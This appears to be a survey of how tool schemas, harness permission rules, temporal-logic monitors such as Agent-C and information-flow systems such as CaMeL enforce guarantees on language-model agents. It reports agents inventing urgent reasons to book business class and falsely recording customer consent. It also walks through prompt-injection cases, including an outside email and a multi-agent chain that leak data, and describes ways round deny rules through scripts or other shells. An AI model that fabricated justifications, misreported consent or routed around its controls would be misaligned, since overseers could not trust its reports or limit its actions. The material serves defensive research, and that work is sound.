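# Structured tool interfaces as a means of enforcing guarantees for language-model agents

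## How language-model agents call tools, and what a system can enforce

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside ordinary software, called the harness, so that it can call tools and see their results. These tools can read files, query databases, start simulations or send mail. The harness offers the tools to the model, checks its calls, runs them and returns the results.

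Tool calls pass through the harness, so developers can put rules there. Some of these rules provide guarantees, which are properties that hold whatever text the model produces, given stated assumptions about the rest of the system. Prompt instructions don't provide guarantees, however reliably the model follows them. Tool interfaces can therefore make agents dependable largely to the extent that people can express good behaviour as rules that code can check.

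### The loop

*How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what shape their inputs take, and the model chooses among them but never runs anything itself.

1. The harness sends the model the user's request along with a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a machine-checkable description of the arguments the tool accepts: fields, types, allowed values.
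2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments.
3. The harness parses the call, checks it against the schema and any other rules, and runs the tool or rejects the call.
4. The harness adds the result, or an error message, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back.
5. The model continues from there, with another call or with its answer.

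The model receives only a tool's schema and results, never the code behind it. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same flow and advises developers to assume that a single reply may contain several calls. The trace is the ordered record of calls, arguments and results. For a few tools, such as web search, the model's vendor runs the loop on its own servers, and the developer's software typically receives the calls only after they have finished. A developer who wants to block such a call therefore depends on the vendor's checks.

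Rejecting a call does not usually end the run. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its specification, *Tools* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of error. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which models are less likely to be able to fix. An out-of-range value produces a tool execution error, which the harness should pass to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. An amendment, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, classified all argument validation failures as tool execution errors so that models could correct them.

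### A schema, a valid call and an invalid one

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* includes a flight-search tool whose schema comes to this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["destination", "departure_date"],
  "properties": {
    "passengers": {"enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10], "type": "integer"},
    "departure_date": {"format": "date", "type": "string"},
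    "destination": {"type": "string"}
  }
}
```

The line about additional properties forbids any field that the schema does not list. This call fits:

```json
{"destination": "Tokyo", "departure_date": "2026-06-01", "passengers": 2}
```

This one does not, because the schema demands an integer and the model has supplied a word:

```json
{"destination": "Tokyo", "departure_date": "2026-06-01", "passengers": "two"}
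```

The digit 2 in quotation marks would also fail, and Anthropic gives both as mistakes a model may make when nothing enforces the schema. In strict mode, Anthropic uses constrained decoding, which excludes every next token that would break the required format, so the model never outputs the invalid call.

Careful schema design prevents further errors. OpenAI warns against a light-switch tool with one flag for "on" and another for "off", since a call could set both. It also tells developers not to make the model fill in what their software already knows. If the harness has the order number from an earlier step, the refund tool can take no arguments, and the harness can add the number. The model then cannot refund the wrong order, though it can still issue an unwanted refund.

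### Four questions about a call

A tool call can be well formed and still fail. The Model Context Protocol's example of a tool execution error is a departure date that has the right format but is in the past. The server replies that the date must be in the future and gives today's date. There are four separate questions to ask about any call: whether it is well formed, whether its preconditions hold, whether the agent has authority to make it, and whether it is sensible.

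Code can always decide whether a call is well formed. It needs only the call and the schema.

Preconditions depend on the state of the world when the call arrives, such as today's date or whether a file exists. Code can check them if it can see that state. Strict decoding does not enforce relationships between fields, constraints from external state, or values the model cannot know. Amazon Web Services' guideline *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* therefore recommends a further check inside the tool, before its main logic runs. It also recommends a separate logical checker for constraints that simple comparisons cannot express, such as a date range that must start before it ends, since each date may be valid by itself.

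Code can check authority, meaning who is asking and what they may do, provided somebody has written the permissions down. AWS suggests checking it at a gateway in front of the tools, with rules such as a payment limit written in a policy language separate from the tools' own code. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, wants the tool's operator to check ownership against the caller's identity on every call rather than rely on the agent's good behaviour. Its example is GitHub, which runs its tool server read-only for agent workflows and sends write operations through a separate job with its own permissions.

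Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how such rules combine. According to Anthropic, the harness checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrower allow rule. A deny rule that names a whole tool hides the tool from the model, while one that names only certain uses leaves the tool visible but blocks matching calls. Many sessions now start in a mode where a classifier, instead of the user, decides most of the remaining cases. The classifier can misjudge a call, so its approval is not a guarantee in the sense used here, though deny rules can still provide one.

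The hard part is checking whether a call is sensible. The flight schema accepts any string as a destination, and a search for Paris when the user asked for Tokyo would pass every check described so far. A call that fits its schema but is wrong or useless for the task is called semantic misuse. Ordinary code cannot detect semantic misuse in general, because that requires knowing what the user wants. However, some of what makes a call sensible is simple enough that engineers can state it as a precondition.

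### Read before edit

A model should usually read a file before changing it. A developer can put that rule in the prompt, and a capable model will mostly follow it, but if it doesn't, the edit still goes through. Claude Code instead puts the rule in its Edit tool, which takes a passage of existing text and a replacement, and applies the change only after a series of checks. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, before version 2.1.208 the harness refused any edit to a file that the model had not read in the current conversation, or that had changed on disk since the model read it. Nothing written in the conversation could override this refusal.

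Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. According to its December 2026 description of the tool, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must still read a file before editing it. Newer models may edit an unread file if the reading tool is available and reading that file would not have required the user's permission. For every model, the passage to replace must match the file exactly, including whitespace, and must occur only once unless the model asks to replace every occurrence. Anthropic allows edits to files that have changed since the last read, arguing that matching against the current content keeps those edits safe.

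That argument is reasonable for small edits, since a model that reproduces a passage exactly probably knows what it is replacing. It is weaker for the Write tool, which overwrites a whole file and has no passage to match. Under the same conditions, newer models may use Write on an existing file they have never read, but they must still read notebooks and files they have seen only in part before overwriting them.

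Even the old rule established only that text from the file had entered the conversation. It could not establish that the model took that text into account, which is presumably what its designers wanted. Some shell commands count as reading the file, including a text search that prints only the matching lines, as long as it prints something.

Even with these qualifications, the harness's rules differ from instructions in the prompt. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. The same holds for prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an outside source as an instruction. The injected text can change which calls the model makes, but it does not by itself change the harness's rules.

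### What a guarantee rests on

Every guarantee of this kind holds only if the rule is correct, the tool is correct, the record is accurate, and there is no other way to produce the same effect. Claude Code's documentation includes an example of a problem with each of these conditions.

Rules can fail silently. If a user tries to block searches of a folder with a deny rule that names the search tool and the folder, Claude Code accepts the rule but never applies it, because it checks searches against the rules for reading. Rules about shell commands match the text of a command, so they may miss the same program invoked in another form. Anthropic states that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program.

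A tool can also report its results incorrectly. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code's search tool reported finding no files when the search engine had rejected the pattern, even if the text was there. A rule requiring the agent to search before claiming that something was absent would still have allowed a false claim, because the agent had searched. For third-party tools, the Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat a tool's annotations about its behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

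The read-before-edit check depends on the harness tracking what the model has read. The harness does not count a read that the system cut short, and a faithful record needs this kind of detail. Records also need protection from later changes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of traces that would reveal tampering.

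The most common gap in enforcement is probably that an agent can reach the same resource by another route. A rule that stops Claude Code's file tools from opening a file also covers shell commands that the harness recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance that the file tools and the shell reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Anthropic addresses this with a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and networks that an agent's commands can reach. The operating system enforces these limits whatever the command looks like. On Windows, a rule against the Bash shell also switches off PowerShell by default, since the agent could otherwise use PowerShell to run what the user had forbidden.

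### From parsed text to enforced schemas

Agent systems separated the model's proposals from the software that executes them before the current interfaces existed. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, traces this idea through systems from 2022 and 2023: MRKL, which routed sub-tasks to calculators and databases; ReAct, which alternated written reasoning with tool use; and Toolformer, which trained a model to decide when to call a tool. Harnesses of that period commonly had to extract the action from free text, and a small change in phrasing could make the parser fail. In 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling, with models trained to emit a function name and arguments, but nothing yet forced the arguments to match a schema. OpenAI added schema enforcement in 2024 with Structured Outputs. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol the same year (Granados, 2026,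 *MCP 2026 changes the rules*) and added schema enforcement for its own models in November 2025 (Anthropic, 2025, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*).

The protocol's July 2026 release made each request self-contained and put the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can authorise a call without parsing its body. The project's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. Enforcement is still not universal. OpenAI's newer API tries to convert a developer's schema to strict mode and falls back to best effort when it cannot, unless the developer has explicitly requested strict mode.

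Models now also write small programs that call several tools in turn. Those programs can reach outside systems only through the tools the developer has enabled, but OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* still recommends direct calls when the work needs approval or each result needs fresh judgment.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs are the only evidence that covers every text a model might produce, including texts nobody has thought of. They depend on assumptions like those above. If the agent can reach the same file through a script, a proof about the harness is still valid but doesn't protect the file.

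Controlled experiments can compare the same tasks with a rule stated in the prompt and with the rule enforced by the interface, measuring how much enforcement changes the results and how much work it leaves unfinished. The findings are specific to the models and tasks tested. Because models change every few months, a gap measured in 2024 may have closed or widened since.

Recorded runs, or traces, show how often agents broke a rule and at which step. Trace validation checks them against explicit rules and can find violations that a correct final answer would hide, but it cannot rule out a violation in the next run. It is also hard to tell from a trace whether a tool output justified a decision. Wang and colleagues point out that an output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a log of calls looks much the same either way.

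Field studies of coding sessions observe how developers approve calls, loosen rules and get tired of approval prompts. These studies usually lack a clean comparison, so it is hard to tell what the tool caused and what the developers would have done anyway.

Vulnerability and incident reports matter most for agents with write access, meaning permission to change files, settings or history in a code repository. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, and readers can often learn from it which assumption failed. The reports are almost no use for estimating how often failures happen, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong and companies choose much of what they disclose.

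## Proofs about the form and order of tool calls

Proofs suit properties that code can check by looking at the calls, such as the form of a single call or the order of several calls. Most of these proofs are short. It is harder to establish exactly what each proof covers and whether the software a developer runs matches the method in the proof.

### Choosing among three values

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. Constrained decoding limits this choice to tokens that could still lead to text that fits a grammar, which the provider compiles from the schema in advance. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero before it picks.

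Anthropic's *Structured outputs* includes a field with three allowed values: "Conversation Topic 1", "Conversation Topic 2" and "Conversation topic 3", the last with a lower-case t. If each word and each digit is a single token, decoding goes like this:

1. After the opening quotation mark, only "Conversation" can come next, even if the model strongly favours another word.
2. Both "Topic" and "topic" can still lead to an allowed value, so the model's own probabilities decide between them.
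3. After "Topic" the only options are 1 and 2. After "topic" the only option is 3.
4. The closing quotation mark ends the value.

No sequence of picks can produce a fourth value, and the proof does not depend on how good the model is or what it has read. But the model can still pick an allowed value that is wrong for the case. If none of the three fits, it must pick one anyway, unless the developer has listed an option for such cases.

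Anthropic uses this example to warn that its service does not guarantee capitalisation. The service may return "Conversation Topic 3" with a capital T, which is not on the list, and the response still completes normally without an error. The same applies to strict tool use, and Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare values. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* makes no exception for capitalisation and tells developers not to worry about invalid values in such a field. The step-by-step argument above is sound, but a developer depends on one company's implementation of it.

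Both companies document other exceptions. A response can fail to fit the schema if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or if the response reaches its length limit. The harness can detect both cases because the response records why generation stopped. Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, quotes a 2024 explanation that a confused model may keep printing valid output without ever closing the object, which can cause it to reach the length limit.

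The companies also support only part of the schema language. Anthropic rejects schemas that contain numeric ranges, string lengths or recursion, while OpenAI's guide includes a recursive schema in which page elements contain other page elements. Most of Anthropic's client libraries remove an unsupported constraint and write it into the field's description instead. An integer field with a minimum of 100 then reaches the model as a plain integer, with the minimum mentioned only in the description. The model may ignore the description, so any guarantee depends on checking the finished output, and only some of the libraries do this.

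Anthropic also limits each request to 20 strict tools, with at most 24 optional parameters across them, since each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar. It suggests reserving strict mode for tools where a violation would cause real problems. An agent with many tools therefore probably has some without this protection.

### Calls that fit together

Constrained decoding handles each tool call separately. When a model writes a small program that passes one tool's result to another as an argument, the tools' separate schemas do not ensure that the result is a valid argument. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) uses an ordinary compiler to check this.

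In LACUNA, a tool is a function in Scala, a programming language whose compiler works out the type of every expression before the program runs. The developer leaves a gap in the program and specifies the type of value it must produce, such as a whole number, and a task in plain language. When the program reaches the gap, the model writes code to fill it. LACUNA compiles this code as if the developer had typed it there, with the same variables and tools available. If the code compiles, it runs. Otherwise, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

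The paper's example of a tool is a simple memory made of four functions:

| Function | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| setMemory | a key and a value, both text | nothing |
| getMemory | a key | the value, if there is one |
| searchMemory | a search text | a list of key–value pairs |
| deleteMemory | a key | nothing |

The model stores the time of a team meeting. Later the user asks it to send a colleague, Alice, a reminder, without giving the time. The model writes code that searches the memory, takes the value from the first match and puts it into an email. The compiler checks that the search returns pairs of strings, that the code unpacks them correctly, and that the email function receives the three strings it needs.

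If the search finds nothing, the code writes "TBD" in place of the time. An email telling Alice that the meeting is "TBD" has the right type, as does one that gives the time of a different meeting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit: "Well-typed is not correct." Types also don't protect against false text in the memory, which matters when outsiders can influence what the agent stores.

The compiler accepts or rejects the code as a whole. In one of the paper's examples, the model must subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. Its code subtracts the 50 but then returns a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. A system that detected the error only when it ran the last line would already have changed the balance.

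Zhao and colleagues add no checker of their own, so the guarantee depends on Scala's compiler. Code can bypass the compiler's checks by looking up functions by name while running or by launching outside programs. Scala's safe mode, which they recommend, forbids both. They also use an optional check that limits which files and connections the model's code can reach. In tests with prompt injections, attacks still succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini. Zhao and colleagues note that the compiler cannot stop a manipulated model from misusing access that the task needs.

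Agents with this protection seem to complete considerably fewer tasks. On 392 simulated customer-service tasks, LACUNA with DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0%, while the reference agent, which makes ordinary tool calls with the same model, solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the two as on par. On the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models write Scala less well than Python because they have seen less of it, so a more familiar language might narrow the gap.

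### A formal language for agent loops

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, applies types to the whole agent. Liu starts with a typed lambda calculus, a minimal formal language of functions in which every expression has a type, and adds model calls, tool calls, memory and loops with a maximum number of passes. Liu checked the two main theorems with the proof software Coq. The first is that a well-typed agent either returns a value of the right type or stops at an explicit check. The second is that a loop capped at *n* passes finishes within *n* passes, assuming that every model call and tool call finishes and that each pass restarts the loop at most once.

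These results are modest, because nearly everything that passes through the calculus has the type "text", so type safety rules out few of the mistakes a model can make in its arguments. Liu also derived a checker for agent configuration files from the calculus and ran it on 835 public ones. The checker flagged 786 (94.1%) as "structurally incomplete", mostly because they listed no tool for ending the run or had no system prompt.

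The 94% figure overstates the share of broken agents, partly because CrewAI, the framework behind more than half of the files, defines its tools in Python code, so its configuration files are incomplete by design. When Liu checked 50 reported errors from other files by hand, 27 were real and 23 concerned settings that the developers had supplied elsewhere. With the Python code included in the analysis, 96% to 100% of the reported errors were real. The more useful figure is probably 88, the number of configurations with no tool for ending the run and no visible substitute.

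### Rules about order

None of the methods so far can express "authenticate before reading an account", because that rule concerns the trace rather than any one call or program. Temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic for this purpose. On a finite trace they mean the following:

- "Always *p*" is true at a position if *p* holds there and at every later position up to the end.
- "Eventually *p*" is true if *p* holds there or at some later position before the trace ends.
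- "Previously *p*" is true if *p* held at some earlier position.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a travel-booking agent as its example. The agent must always check the distance of a route before booking that route. If the distance is under 500 km, it must never book a flight on that route afterwards. A booking must also eventually succeed. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so checking Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

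Software that enforces such rules has to judge a trace that is still growing. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) distinguishes permanent from provisional violations. A violation is permanent if no continuation of the trace would satisfy the rule. It is provisional if the trace would break the rule by ending now but some continuation would satisfy it.

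Once X has happened without an earlier Y, the rule "never X before Y" is permanently violated, because later calls cannot change the order. Logicians call a rule a safety property if every violation becomes permanent at some definite point in the trace. The harness can enforce "never X before Y" by checking the past trace before it runs X and refusing the request if Y has not happened.

A rule of the form "Y must eventually happen" can't be refuted until the run ends, because the agent's next call might still be Y. Xiao and colleagues give the example that every trigger must eventually get a response. After a trigger with no response, their system keeps the rule active and lets the agent continue. If the session ends in that state, the rule has failed, although no single call violated it. They prove that, for safety properties, checking during the run gives the same verdict as checking the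 finished trace, provided the rule's assumptions about the environment hold. The two verdicts can differ for "eventually" rules.

A deadline changes this, because an agent can miss it before the run ends. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies a logic with time limits to recorded runs. Anand and colleagues instead treat the agent's announcement that it has finished as a tool call, and block that call while a duty is unfulfilled. "Book the trip eventually" then becomes "never finish before booking", which the harness can enforce. The harness still can't make the model book anything, and if the run crashes or reaches its step limit first, it will end with the duty unfulfilled.

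A duty can also become impossible to fulfill before the run ends, because a "must eventually" rule combined with a prohibition may leave the agent with no way to comply. Anand and colleagues therefore model each run as a game between the agent and its environment, and MENTOR also blocks calls that would make a later violation unavoidable.

### Agent-C

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Agent-C to enforce rules about the order of tool calls, and proved that it does. Their main example comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. A shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. A customer named Sofia Li asks to return a camera and gives an order number. The researchers first tried a guardrail called DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each step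 against the written policy. With DynaGuard in place, the agent still looked up the order and disclosed its details without confirming who was asking.

In Agent-C, developers write the policy in a small rule language. Its central construct, Before, has four parts: the call that the rule restricts, a condition on when the restriction applies, the call that must have come earlier, and a condition that connects the two calls. Other constructs can require the agent to close every file it opens, or forbid a delete command from ever receiving a certain path. Agent-C translates all of them into first-order logic. The identity rule comes to this:

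```
For every time t:
  if the call at t is get_order_details for order o,
  then at some earlier time s:
    the call at s was find_user_id_by_email,
    its output was not "Error: user not found",
    its output is the recorded owner of o at time t,
    and o exists at time t.
```

Checking the last two lines requires facts from the shop's database, not just the order of calls. Agent-C reads these facts through functions that the tools' developers supply. A rule that only required some earlier lookup would let a customer authenticate as themselves and then read someone else's order.

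Agent-C handles each proposed call as follows:

1. The model writes a tool name and arguments, and Agent-C checks the basic types of the arguments.
2. Agent-C reads the facts that the rules need from the tools' stored data.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and combines the trace and the rules into a single formula.
4. It passes the formula to Z3, a solver that determines whether any assignment of values makes a formula true.
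5. If the formula can be true, the harness runs the call. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.

Kamath and colleagues define a trace as compliant if at least one way of continuing and ending the run obeys the rules, which is exactly when the formula can be true. They considered requiring every continuation to obey the rules, but that test would reject nearly every unfinished run, since almost any of them could still go wrong.

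How Agent-C responds to a rejected call depends on its access to the model. With open-weight models, it rewinds the text to the start of the call and makes the same mistake less likely on the next attempt. Commercial providers do not reveal the full token probabilities, so for their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. Both methods enforce the same rules, but rewinding discards fewer tokens. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, it discarded about 18 tokens on average, compared with 257 for resending the prompt, and the agent completed more tasks (42.1% against 36.5%). If every attempt fails, Agent-C adds a harmless error message to the trace for the model to use at the next step.

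### The theorem and its proof

The central theorem is that a compliant trace stays compliant when a tool call returned by Agent-C is added to it. The proof covers the only two ways Agent-C can return a call. In the first, the solver has just found that the trace, the new call and the rules can all be true together, which is the definition of compliance. In the second, Agent-C returns its own error message, which no rule mentions and which changes no data.

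After the tool runs, the harness adds the tool's output to the trace. Kamath and colleagues argue that this cannot break compliance, because rules in the language can refer only to the outputs of earlier calls. The empty trace is compliant unless the rules contradict one another, and each step preserves compliance, so by induction every run that ends normally is compliant.

This argument does not depend on the model's behaviour, so the theorem holds even under prompt injection. This is the main advantage over using a second model as a judge.

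The theorem covers only runs that end normally. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and the model opens a file and then writes its final answer. Agent-C detects that the run may not end there and ends it in an error state. The theorem does not cover that run, and the file stays open. Agent-C therefore guarantees that the agent makes no forbidden calls, but not that it makes every required one.

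### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 ordinary tasks from τ-bench and 34 adversarial tasks of their own, in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Across all the tasks, Agent-C raised conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the policy, from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. It raised utility, the share of tasks the agent completed while keeping to the policy, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

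The breakdown shows where the violations occurred:

| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C, ordinary tasks | Conformance without Agent-C, adversarial tasks | Utility, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 23.5% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 47.1% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 78.4% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

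With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every row, as the theorem implies, so the experiment mainly confirms that the implementation works. The results without Agent-C are more informative. With the policy in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it in most ordinary retail conversations but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones, and it completed the harmful task in 5 of the 17. These results are from 2025, and newer models may well follow a written policy more reliably.

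Blocking policy violations can raise utility because a task that the agent completes by breaking the policy counts as a failure. Some of these failures become successes when Agent-C blocks the violation and the model finds a permitted route. Full conformance doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its tasks, since an agent can obey every rule without doing anything useful. With Agent-C, both models still failed more than half the time on the airline tasks.

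Smaller models gained more. On ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-8B's conformance rose from 23.5% to 100%, and its utility from 11.3% to 42.1%. Agent-C did not always beat the alternatives on utility. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, an older rule-based system called AgentSpec reached 38.7% against Agent-C's 35.8%, although AgentSpec let violations through in about a fifth of the tasks. Agent-C also took 44% longer than an unrestricted agent on ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B.

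### Systems since Agent-C

Several groups have since built related systems. Xiao and colleagues compile each rule into a finite automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as calls arrive, so their system does not have to query a solver about the whole trace at every call. The automaton can also check recorded runs. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses temporal rules to measure and enforce compliance and to train agents to comply.

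According to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), CaMeLoT checks an agent's entire plan against temporal rules before any of it runs, and VIGIL also checks how values pass from one call to another. Checking the whole plan could reveal a dead end earlier than checking call by call, but the agent must have a plan in advance.

When MENTOR blocks a call, it also suggests one that would make progress, because Anand and colleagues found that an agent whose calls are blocked without explanation may keep attempting blocked calls and never finish. The tradeoff is some uncertainty, since many tool outputs are in ordinary language and MENTOR uses a language model to turn them into the facts that its rules refer to. If that model mislabels an output, the formal check works from a false fact.

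### How far the theorem reaches

Agent-C's theorem applies to the rules as written and cannot show that they express the policy. The paper's own examples show how easily the two can differ. One shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but the identity rule that Kamath and colleagues print accepts only the email lookup. Unless another rule covered identification by name and postcode, Agent-C would wrongly turn away customers who used it.

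Agent-C's refund rule, by contrast, is looser than the policy. The policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The printed rule allows any payment method that matches the original or whose identifier contains the words "gift card". It does not check that the card exists or that the customer owns it. The refund tool may check this itself, but Agent-C's guarantee does not cover it.

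A policy can also be weak even when the rule captures it exactly. Here, Agent-C perfectly enforces a policy that treats anyone who knows a customer's email address as that customer.

Language models can help write the rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into rules, and the agent's conformance and utility under them matched those under the handwritten rules. In MENTOR, one model translates the manual while another writes example traces to test the translation. Anand and colleagues say that agreement between the translation and the traces does not prove that the rules capture every requirement. People still have to read the rules, and the small gaps in the refund example suggest that they need to do so closely.

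The theorem also depends on what the tools report. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data while Agent-C is running. In a real shop, staff and other software often change orders. If an order changes after the check but before the call runs, Agent-C will have approved the call based on outdated information.

User approval raises a similar problem. Some τ-bench policies require the customer's explicit consent before the agent acts. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records this consent in the trace, and the rules can require a call to it. But the agent makes the call, so the trace shows only that the agent reported consent, not that the customer gave it. Such reports can be false. Anand and colleagues found that agents in their travel example often invented an urgent reason so that they could try to book business class. A harness could avoid this problem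 by recording the customer's answer without going through the model.

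## Proofs about where data came from, in tool arguments and in memory

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails comes from an outsider and tells the agent to send the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model follows this instruction, its call fits the email tool's schema and would also satisfy a rule that the agent must read the mailbox before sending email. The call is harmful because an outsider chose its arguments.

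*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate prompt injection. The injected text can also arrive in a web page, a document or any other tool result. Developers can train models to resist it or filter it out, but neither method gives a guarantee. The proofs in this section limit what outside text can affect, even if it fools the model.

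### Labels on data

Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, labels each piece of data and computes the label of anything derived from it. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text that draws on both.

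Costa and colleagues give two rules that a harness can check before each call:

- **Trusted action:** a call with real consequences may run only if the choice of tool and all the arguments come from trusted data.
- **Permitted flow:** data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

Either rule would stop the email to the outside address. The permitted-flow rule alone would limit the damage from prompt injection but not prevent it, since an attacker could still make the agent send unwanted messages to permitted readers.

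The harness cannot determine which parts of a conversation influenced the model's output, so to be safe it has to give the output the combined label of everything the model has read. Once the model has read one outside email, the trusted-action rule would block every message the agent tried to send, including the summary the user asked for. To avoid this, designers keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

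### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two models, an arrangement that Willison had proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan for the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores their results in variables, which the privileged model does not see.
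3. When the task requires understanding untrusted text, the program calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their records to a policy, an ordinary Python function that allows or denies the call.

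Nikolaou and colleagues give an example in which the agent finds Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him a message. The plan comes to this:

```python
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant("Find Bob's address in: " + messages, EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Someone who posts an injection in the channel cannot add a fourth line to this program, because the model that wrote it never reads the channel. But the injection can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the message would then go to the wrong person. Only a policy can prevent that. Nikolaou and colleagues list one that forbids direct messages to any recipient taken from untrusted data. It would block the attack, but it would also block the plan when there is no attack, since Bob's real address comes from the channel too.

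*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's basic guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls follow a plan fixed by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add new branches. Policies written by developers add a guarantee about the arguments of tool calls, which is only as good as the policies. Both guarantees assume that the interpreter works correctly. Debenedetti and colleagues left formal verification to future work, so CaMeL rests on an argument about its design rather than a machine-checked proof.

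### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before anyone has seen that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL agents performed reasonably. Even then, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that one agent delegates to four specialists. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planners seem to cope better with the restriction.

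Tasks in which the agent must keep changing its plan are harder. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of such tasks, AgentDyn, on which CaMeL completed none. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt, because it has to generate long programs.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with such defences on newly written injection cases. Attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defence and in 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. A filter called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. With so few, the difference between 2.5% and 7.5% may be chance, but the difference in completed tasks is much too large to be.

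### CaMeL with several agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents use other agents as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read the applicant database, which contained an injection. The coordinating agent then put the resulting summary, including the injection, into its instructions to the third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's privileged model treated all of this text as a trusted request from its user, and the agent sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

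Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They assume that an agent can pass the result of any of its tools to any other tool, including another agent. Under this assumption, any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually.

Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two separate inputs: a message that its privileged model reads and a set of variables that the model cannot see. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. This lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

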